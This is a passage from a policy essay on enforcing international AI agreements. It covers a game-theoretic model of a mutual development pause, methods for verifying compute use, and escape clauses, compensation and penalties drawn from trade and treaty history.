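The follower can advance through its own research and through diffusion, the economists' term for learning the leader's methods. In the example, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first and closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn each month, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

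The pause stops countries from improving their models but not from expanding their data centres. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months and its research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats in month 24 has the same gap to close as at the start, but four times the research capacity.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Value of pausing, after paying for monitoring |
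|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but doing so would leave each with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Both would refuse to continue, although neither had cheated and the visible gap between their models had not changed.

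A fixed deadline for detecting violations would also become too long. Detecting any breach within ten months would be soon enough at the start, but a follower that cheated in month 12 could catch up in 8.61 months.

How long the agreement lasts depends mainly on how fast computing grows. If computing doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If it stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months. A treaty could try to stop this growth by limiting chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, two of which include such a limit.

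### Cheaper monitoring, closer rivals and shared safety work

Gan varies the example one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Cannot start |
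| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The example assumes a 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until too little of the pause is left for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart.

When rivals are closer together, they have less time to respond to each other. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Cheaper monitoring can make up for this, because halving its cost lowers the critical window to 3.45 months.

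If the two countries' models are equally good, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once. Whether an agreement is possible then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. The agreement cannot start if a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed work, but it can last until month 12.4 if that lead takes 12 months.

A supplier coalition can therefore help a mutual limit last. The paper represents hardware restrictions roughly as a one-quarter cut in the follower's own research speed, which lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which the follower learns the leader's methods lengthens that time to 14.9 months.

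But the follower also has to want the agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Gan's main example avoids this objection by assuming that the follower would win half of the control in a race despite being behind. If the leader instead expects to win 60 percent, the follower gains less from pausing and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement fails after three months. A wider lead would give the leader more time to respond but the follower less reason to agree, and Gan's model does not combine these effects.

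Shared safety work is the most promising variation because it makes the agreement more valuable. If the follower matches the leader's safety research, the risk during the pause falls by about a third, from 10 to 6.8 percent in the example. Pausing is worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and monitoring is worth more. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to verify the safety research too, but the agreement would still last longer than in the main example unless this raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

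### When restarting is too dangerous to threaten

Monitoring deters a breach only if the country that discovers it would restart development. In the example, restarting recovers strategic control worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. It adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in expected losses from a riskier race, so the country gains 0.4 overall.

Gan takes the rates of progress from a much more dangerous scenario, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. Restarting would then recover only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the added development cost alone. The leader would rather wait, and because the follower would know this, no amount of monitoring would deter the follower.

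Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so after 6.1 months the threat to race becomes believable. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. The two countries would need some way to get through the first six months, when neither could rely on the threat.

A much safer technology causes the opposite problem. If a race carried a 28 percent risk, the threat to restart would be believable from the first day, but pausing would bring little benefit. The agreement would last about three days at the original cost of monitoring and 5.3 months at half that cost.

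### How a budget squeeze or a scare ends the agreement

A budget crisis makes each unit of spending on inspectors more burdensome. If it raised η by a quarter, from 27 to 33.75, the critical window would lengthen to about 8.6 months. The follower's catch-up time reaches that level around month 12, so the agreement would end seven months early. If η rose by about three-quarters, the agreement would not start at all.

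Governments could also keep the agreement but quietly cut inspections. Suppose that in month 6 they are paying for the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, and then cut it by a fifth. Cheating would then be worth about 2.62, compared with 2.5 for complying. A finance ministry could therefore cause a violation by cutting the inspection budget, without any official intending one.

A competitive scare, like the one over DeepSeek's R1, changes what governments believe about each other. Suppose that a similar surprise in month 12 of a pause convinces the leader that the follower's own research is about twice as productive as previously thought, and that the follower depends less on the leader's methods. The leader would then estimate the follower's catch-up time at 5.91 months instead of 8.61. That is below the critical window, so an agreement that seemed to have seven months left would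 end at once, even if the follower had done nothing during the pause to cause this.

Governments might also decide that control of AI is worth more than they had thought. If that value rises from 4 to 5, the payoff from cheating increases more than the payoff from pausing, and the agreement would end around month 14.

Greater fear of the technology can make an agreement last longer, up to a point. If an accident persuaded both governments that the risk from a race was 50 percent instead of 40, they would gain more from pausing, and the agreement could last until about month 28. If a worse accident raised their estimate above about 53 percent, the threat to restart would no longer be believable, which would undermine the agreement.

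### What the model assumes

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust. It holds in every variation that starts with a window, and doubling AI's development time moves the end date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

The main example also holds the follower's window for answering a secret advance by the leader at 12 months, even though the leader's computing grows too. If a 12-month advance by the leader would be decisive, the follower's window shrinks faster than the leader's window for answering the follower, and the agreement ends at month 12.4.

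The model counts the follower's advance as a success once the follower's AI systems surpass the leader's frozen ones. But even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months before restarting, the leader would still reach the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The results therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for a military or cyber operation.

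How much a pause improves safety depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. In the simulations, a 24-month pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if it can and a 79 percent chance if it cannot.

Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm. If they sometimes did, countries could restart over a violation that had not happened, much as firms in the cartel models start price wars when demand falls even though no firm has cheated.

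The cost of being inspected is the most important omission for a real negotiation. In the model, inspection costs only money.

### When inspection itself is the threat

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, assume nearly the opposite, that the cost of employing inspectors is "typically negligible" compared with the costs of arming and war. In their account, governments fear what inspectors might learn. An inspector checking a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, or how weak its other defences are.

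This is the dilemma described earlier for technologies with both civilian and military uses, where any inspection may reveal too little or too much. An inspection reveals too much if the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections reveal nothing of military value except whether a side is cheating, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the other side can respond.

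They test this on three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They could not agree to limit aircraft or armies, because factories and conscripts could quickly switch from civilian to military use. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain resisted them, partly because they would have shown France how few weapons Britain had.

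Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, even once it had suspended its weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, so Iraq may have feared that inspections would help remove him. The most disputed sites included his palaces and the office that protected him. Many scholars think instead that Iraq wanted Iran to believe it still had the weapons, but Coe and Vaynman rely on later research that found no evidence for this.

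The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows a way around the problem. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides agreed to more limited inspections. At one factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

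The problem is probably severe for AI because model weights are so easy to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* also implies that inspections must become more intensive as the pause goes on. Members could therefore refuse to let inspectors see more before they refuse to pay more, in which case cheaper inspections would not help.

Private companies may also object to inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest data centres, and only for tampering with remote monitoring equipment.

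Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be easier when a trusted third party inspects, when satellites or other sensors can replace visits, or when the societies are open. The United States and China may have trouble finding a third party they both trust, and the Iraqi case shows how quickly a government can compromise one. Most tools researchers now propose for AI are attempts to build something like the missile sensor.

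### Declared data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what countries declare and finding what they hide. In a declared data centre, inspectors would check whether the chips are serving customers, as the operator claims, or training a forbidden model.

To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and classes these records as usable today. Software can also recognise training from power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

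*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable that leaves a data centre. The devices would compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if the data change, for everything that passes. An auditor could later ask for selected data, check that they match their hashes, and have them examined in a secure facility. The design does not require the two countries to trust the same processor. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

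Inspectors could also use sensors to check whether a chip's electricity use matches the work its owner declares. This research is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 in a test set-up, whereas a real inspection might cover a hundred thousand chips of several kinds.

Where no method gives enough assurance, inspectors can insist that operators switch the chips off. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for this and would have inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. A shutdown is easier to verify than any form of use, but the owner loses all the chips' commercial value.

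### Chip counts and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would consent.

Chips already sold are the weak point in detection. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, so inspectors have to look for the buildings to find hidden sites.

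| Chips in the site (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What stands outside | Can a satellite find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those at hospitals and supermarkets | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | No |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the sites it examined. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an owner who hides a site carefully might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

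That could be enough for a decisive secret advance. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the abandoned American control on model weights, in about a month. In Gan's main example, the follower learns so much from the leader that its own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing would achieve. If the leader had 1.2 million H100s, that share would be about 20,000 H100s. This rough comparison suggests that a follower able to keep learning the leader's methods might need only a site small enough for inspectors to miss.

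The draft superintelligence treaty would monitor groups as small as 16 H100s. Satellites reliably find sites about 600 times as large, so the treaty would depend heavily on declarations, sales records and informers.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. It would monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip and could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or block forbidden work. It could report that no large training run had taken place without revealing the model or the data, as the missile sensor did for factories.

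Each side would worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the rivals design the device together, or that each supplies its own processor and the chip works only when both agree. Inspectors would also dismantle a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That might deter cheating with many chips, but an attacker who wants to steal a model may need to compromise only one.

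These devices do not exist yet. Ansari finds that the tools treaties need most are the least developed, and cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2027, the meters would be common between mid-2032 and 2035, barely in time for a pause like the one in Plan A. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably falsify them.

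For a pause that began sooner, inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage, which Baker and colleagues list as the methods that need the least preparation. How reliable these methods are depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are, so a project with a small staff would be hard to expose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends a step that governments could take now, building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

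*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established, and proposes using checks on exported chips to test methods for later international agreements. The American and Chinese governments would still have to accept foreign scrutiny of their own companies, which neither has done. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a developer, and the American proposal to create such a role is not law.

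Researchers from both countries are working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues set out ways to turn safety commitments into claims that the other side could check. They concluded that more research and testing is needed to find arrangements both governments would accept.

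## Escape clauses, compensation and penalties

A government may want to keep a limit on AI chips and computing but find it too difficult in a year with a recession or an election. Inspections can show its partners whether it is complying, but they don't make complying easier. Negotiators can let the government leave temporarily, pay it to stay, or penalize it for leaving.

### The price of a temporary exit

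An *escape clause* lets a party suspend its obligations for a time under stated conditions. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that if parties must give something up each time they use the clause, they will use it sparingly rather than whenever complying is inconvenient. They also argue that an agreement with such a clause lasts longer than one without.

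In one model, governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the gain from breaking the agreement changes every round as pressure from domestic companies rises and falls. Each government can keep to the limit, cheat, or use an escape clause, which lets it openly break the limit for one round, pay a penalty and then return to the agreement. The other side tolerates this because it may want to do the same one day. No court has to collect the penalty, because a government would rather pay it than lose the agreement.

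This example uses the two countries that withhold machines, with C = 10, R = 4, T = 16 and δ = 0.6. In an ordinary year a country gains 6 by selling, and suppose its sales reduce the partner's payoff by 8. Each year each country has a one-in-ten chance of a crisis that doubles its gain to 12, and the two countries never have crises in the same year. A country that uses the escape clause pays its partner. The last column gives the present value of what each country earns beyond its earnings under open selling.

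| Price of escape | What the countries do | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both escape every year | 0 |
| 8 | Each escapes only in a crisis | 16 |
| 11 | Whichever has a crisis first cheats, and the agreement ends | 12.3 |

If using the escape clause costs 8, no country will pay to gain 6, but a country in crisis will pay to gain 12, and its payment covers the partner's loss. If it costs 11, a country in crisis does better by cheating, because it avoids the payment and loses future benefits worth only 9.6. One of the two countries has a crisis every five years on average, so at that price the agreement rarely lasts long.

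Any price between 6 and 9.6 works in this example, whatever the size of the crisis. A country whose gain jumped to 30 would still rather pay 8 and keep the agreement than cheat and lose 9.6.

The clause is less useful for a government that has become impatient. If δ fell to 0.45, the most a country would pay to keep the agreement would drop to 5.2. Any price it was willing to pay would then be too low to stop it from escaping in ordinary years, so no price would work.

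Rosendorff and Milner assume that the two countries' shocks are independent, though they think their main result would hold without this assumption. That is less certain for a supplier coalition, because if every member's machine makers were in trouble at once, all the members could use the escape clause together and the target could stock up from all of them.

### Pressure that partners cannot measure

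Partners can usually see that a government is under pressure, but they cannot check how much. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, show that this makes an escape clause worthless if governments can use it without compensation or penalty. In their model, two governments agree on a normal tariff ceiling and a higher one for exceptional times. Both governments then always claim exceptional pressure, because the higher ceiling still lets them set any lower tariff they like, so only the higher ceiling limits tariffs.

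They study three rules that would make a government under mild pressure prefer the normal ceiling:

- It must charge exactly the higher tariff, which is more than it wants.
- It must pay its trading partner.
- It must wait before it can use the clause again.

If governments are patient enough, payments let them reach the tariffs that are best for the two countries together. The waiting rule also improves on a single fixed ceiling, at least when governments are patient and when mild and severe pressure are about equally likely. It has the practical advantage of requiring no payments.

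### How trade and currency clauses worked

Trade agreements contain the best-tested escape clauses, known as safeguards. According to METI's *Safeguards*, a Japanese government guide, the first such clause is said to have appeared in a 1943 treaty between the United States and Mexico. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, included one in 1947. A government that raised a tariff under the clause owed the exporting country compensation.

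One American free trade agreement has a clause of this kind (International Trade Administration, 2023). The country raising the tariff must offer concessions worth as much as the new duties, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides cannot agree within 30 days, the exporting country may raise its own tariffs by an equivalent amount, but only while the safeguard lasts.

Governments mostly avoided compensating their trading partners. Rosendorff and Milner count 150 uses of GATT's escape clause between 1950 and 1994, against more than 2,000 antidumping cases since 1970. Antidumping duties require no compensation, because the importing country accuses the exporter of selling unfairly. Governments also pressed exporters to limit their own shipments. Exporters often accepted because they could charge more for what they still sold, which Bagwell and Staiger regard as a form of cash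 payment. An escape clause that requires compensation therefore works only if governments have no easier way to escape their commitments.

When governments founded the WTO, they reduced the penalty for using safeguards by suspending the right to retaliate for a safeguard's first three years. They also banned "voluntary" export limits. Bagwell and Staiger urge caution about suspending retaliation, because the threat of it discourages false claims. They add that the new rules include a waiting period, and that the WTO's stronger courts might expose false claims directly.

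The American steel tariffs of 2002 suggest that court rulings and the threat of retaliation work together. President Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent that March. WTO judges ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs that December.

Members of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a currency agreement, could originally negotiate a new exchange rate when the old one became untenable. They grew less willing to allow this as they moved towards a single currency. Rosendorff and Milner think this reluctance to adjust rates contributed to the crisis of 1992, when Britain and Italy left the mechanism.

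### Leaving gold in wartime

Countries on the gold standard had an unwritten escape clause for war. Britain stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed in 1821 at the old price. The United States suspended payments in gold during its Civil War and resumed in 1879, also at the prewar price. The economists Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland have argued that investors understood gold as a rule with an exception for emergencies, and kept lending because they expected the government to return to gold.

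The harm from this exit came afterwards. American wholesale prices had roughly doubled during the war, and they had to fall by about half before paper dollars regained their old value in gold. This took 14 years and hurt farmers and other debtors. A government that did not restore its currency's value found it harder to borrow in later wars. France had let its paper money collapse in the 1790s, and Napoleon had to finance his wars largely from taxes and conquered countries rather than loans.

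War works unusually well as a trigger for an escape clause because everyone can see it, governments seldom start wars in order to print money, and investors can expect the government to return to its commitment when the war ends. A recession is also visible, but there is no clear point at which it becomes bad enough to justify leaving, or at which the excuse expires.

The exception lost credibility after the First World War. Britain returned to gold at the old price, which hurt its economy, while France returned with the franc at about a fifth of its prewar value. None of the large countries that left gold in the 1930s went back at the old price.

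### Paying allies for lost sales

In a supplier coalition, the leader may have to pay the members that bear the highest costs. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allies. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking tools in 2023, some policymakers and company leaders in Tokyo feared that Beijing would retaliate against Japanese firms.

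Compensation can be affordable, as in the earlier example of a leader and two allies. Ally B gets 7 from restraint, 15 from selling alone and 6 when everyone sells. A payment of 2.6 a round is just enough to keep B in the agreement. If ally A demanded the same, the leader would pay 5.2 to protect an agreement worth 8 to it.

But the leader must also have a reason to keep its promise to pay. It keeps paying B because B could otherwise go back to selling. If B's Chinese customers have found another supplier, B no longer has that option, and the leader can stop paying without losing B's cooperation. An ally that foresees this will want the money in advance or will refuse to stop selling. A recession makes the problem worse, since the leader's budget shrinks just as allies need more help.

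In past sanctions, compensation tended to go to the countries whose cooperation mattered most. The UN Charter lets a country that loses money by enforcing sanctions consult the Security Council, but does not entitle it to payment. After the UN embargo on Iraq in 1990, 21 countries asked for help. Donors sent large sums to Turkey, Egypt and Jordan, whose cooperation was most important, and much less to the others.

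Allies in the chip dispute have received exemptions more often than money. The waivers for South Korean factories in China protected a large investment, since SK Hynix had about 40 percent of its DRAM capacity in Wuxi before the 2022 controls, according to *The Alliance Tax* (2026), a prize essay from China Focus. The essay argues that the United States could offer industrial support, government purchases and shared technology, but has offered these inconsistently and only under pressure.

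### What Pax Silica offers its members

Pax Silica is the main American programme that could deliver such payments. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Its founding declaration is not binding, and by September 2026 it had 24 signatories, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the EU expects new opportunities for European business.

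The money on offer is small, and most of it is not meant to make up for lost sales. Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund* quotes the official announcement that Washington "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" $250 million for minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing. That is less than 3 percent of what ASML earned in China in 2025. Washington would also administer an investment consortium including Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) puts the members' assets at up to $1 trillion, but that counts everything they manage, not what they have promised to invest. Most of the consortium's money would therefore come from the partners.

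Another $50 million or so is meant for a system that tracks AI-related cargo, starting in Panama. According to the US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), only American organisations could apply to build it. Members also get "concierge" help buying American AI products, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the related export programme.

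Pax Silica could still help allies indirectly. New mines and refineries could reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals, so Beijing would have less to threaten them with. That will take years, and *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) found few tangible results by the summer of 2026. The largest project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. Its framework was still under negotiation in late November, according to The Philippine Star's *Make Pax Silica work for Filipinos* (2026).

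On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It defines the technologies they want to protect and proposes five working groups, but sets no payments, penalties or terms for temporary exit.

In October 2025 Washington was seeking $350 billion of investment from South Korea, and Japan had already promised $550 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. Those were tariff deals that did not include chip controls, but a government that has just promised Washington hundreds of billions of dollars may doubt that Washington will pay it for lost machine sales.

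### The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were meeting the limits were exempt.

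The penalty grew as more countries joined. At first, an outsider could trade with the many other countries that had not joined. Once most of the large economies were members, an outsider had trouble selling refrigerators abroad or buying CFCs for its own factories. The threat was credible because members had little to lose by carrying it out. They were giving up CFCs anyway, and their manufacturers were glad to face less foreign competition.

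China and India at first stayed out, objecting mainly to the cost. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The revised treaty also stated that poorer members' ability to meet their obligations would depend on the promised aid. Donors could therefore expect less compliance if they stopped paying, which made their promise more believable than an ordinary pledge.

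South Korea provides some evidence that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions could persuade a country to join without financial aid. It exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, and it joined in 1992 without drawing on the treaty's fund. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and the economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions were central to the treaty's success.

Still, it is hard to separate the effect of the penalties from that of the fund, since both mattered most in the early 1990s. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes at the time, which made joining cheaper. And American officials had estimated that the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs would far exceed the cost even if it acted alone, so the United States, at least, did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Penalties may be less effective where the leading members are tempted to cheat.

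### Penalties that one member sets

The United States has mostly set penalties on its own. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which directed the president to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents granted exceptions because weakening an ally would have hurt the United States more than the sales did. The MATCH Act would subject allies' machines to US licensing if the allies do not tighten their own rules. This threat is easier to carry out because the burden would fall mainly on the allies' companies.

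Exclusion is a weak threat when membership is worth little. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter warning countries that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined a rival initiative. Reuters could not establish when officials would send it. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* identifies the rival as a Chinese-led AI organisation and Kazakhstan as the only country known to belong to both. The United States wants Kazakhstan's minerals, so expelling it would harm both countries.

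Canada's case suggests that threats cannot fully replace compensation. Canada had matched the American tariff of 100 percent on Chinese electric cars, and China retaliated with tariffs on canola, a major Canadian farm export. In January 2026 Canada agreed to cut the car tariff to 6.1 percent for a limited number of vehicles, while China would cut its canola tariff from 84 to 15 percent. American officials said Canada would regret the deal, China Focus reports. China's retaliation was a definite cost to Canada, and the United States had paid nothing to offset it.

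This fits the study of 81 price-fixing cartels described earlier, in which those that compensated members for lost sales broke up less often and those that punished members broke up more often. Penalties also have a more basic weakness because they last only as long as the country imposing them is willing to maintain them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes this argument about controls that depend on one dominant country.

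### The H200 terms as an escape clause

Washington's terms for selling H200 chips to China resemble an escape clause because they cap the quantity and charge a fee. But no other coalition member agreed to them, and they specify no emergency or end date. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government that uses an escape clause bears a cost. Here the 25 percent fee goes to the US Treasury, which gives Washington a reason to keep allowing sales.

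If the charge applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 2026, it would bring in $600 million, more than twice the planned Pax Silica Fund. Under a priced escape clause, much of that would go to the Netherlands and Japan, because the sales make those countries' own controls less useful.

### Terms for a supplier coalition

A supplier coalition could use escape clauses, compensation and penalties, because its members bear unequal costs and the leader can afford to pay. An escape clause would need a test that outsiders can check, such as a specified fall in a toolmaker's published revenue. Under the WTO's safeguards agreement, an import quota normally may not cut imports below their average over three recent years. A chip coalition could adapt this minimum into a maximum by capping emergency exports at a past average.

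Members would also have to decide what a government may sell when it uses the escape clause. Servicing and rented computing, which a supplier can cut off, are safer to allow than sales of machines that the buyer keeps. The government using the clause would pay the other members and then wait before using it again.

Trade penalties on outsiders are less promising for AI chips than they were for CFCs. Members of the ozone treaty could do without an outsider's refrigerators, but a chip coalition would hurt itself by refusing South Korean memory chips if South Korea stayed out.

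### Terms for a mutual limit

An escape clause is riskier in a mutual limit on AI development than in a trade agreement. A government that resumed training for a year would keep the resulting model, and its rival might not recover the lost ground. Arms control treaties usually don't allow temporary exits. They let a party withdraw permanently after giving notice, which was six months in the treaty limiting missile defences. Rosendorff and Milner argue that this is because arms control exposes leaders to fewer sudden domestic pressures than trade does. Limits on AI may not have that advantage, because developers and their investors would press hard for relief.

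A notice period is probably the better compromise. A withdrawing party would keep to the limit and keep admitting inspectors until its notice expired, which would give the others time to prepare. In one variation of Gan's model, the leader needed two months to restart, so three months' notice would be enough in that case. The parties could also set a renewal date early enough that the others could still respond to a secret advance, instead of promising a long pause that they may be unable to monitor.

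Trade law allows an equivalent response to a breach, and the same rule could help with small breaches of computing limits. If one country exceeded the limit on a training run, the other could do a run of the same size. This would preserve the balance between them and give both a reason not to breach the limit first, but it would not undo the added danger.

Compensation would have to address the follower's fear of remaining behind permanently. The leader could share safety research or access to its models, although shared methods might also help the follower advance in secret. Penalties on outsiders suit a mutual limit better than a supplier coalition. If the United States and China both kept to a limit, they and their suppliers could refuse advanced chips to any country that hosted forbidden training. As under the ozone treaty, they could exempt countries that let inspectors confirm their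 compliance.
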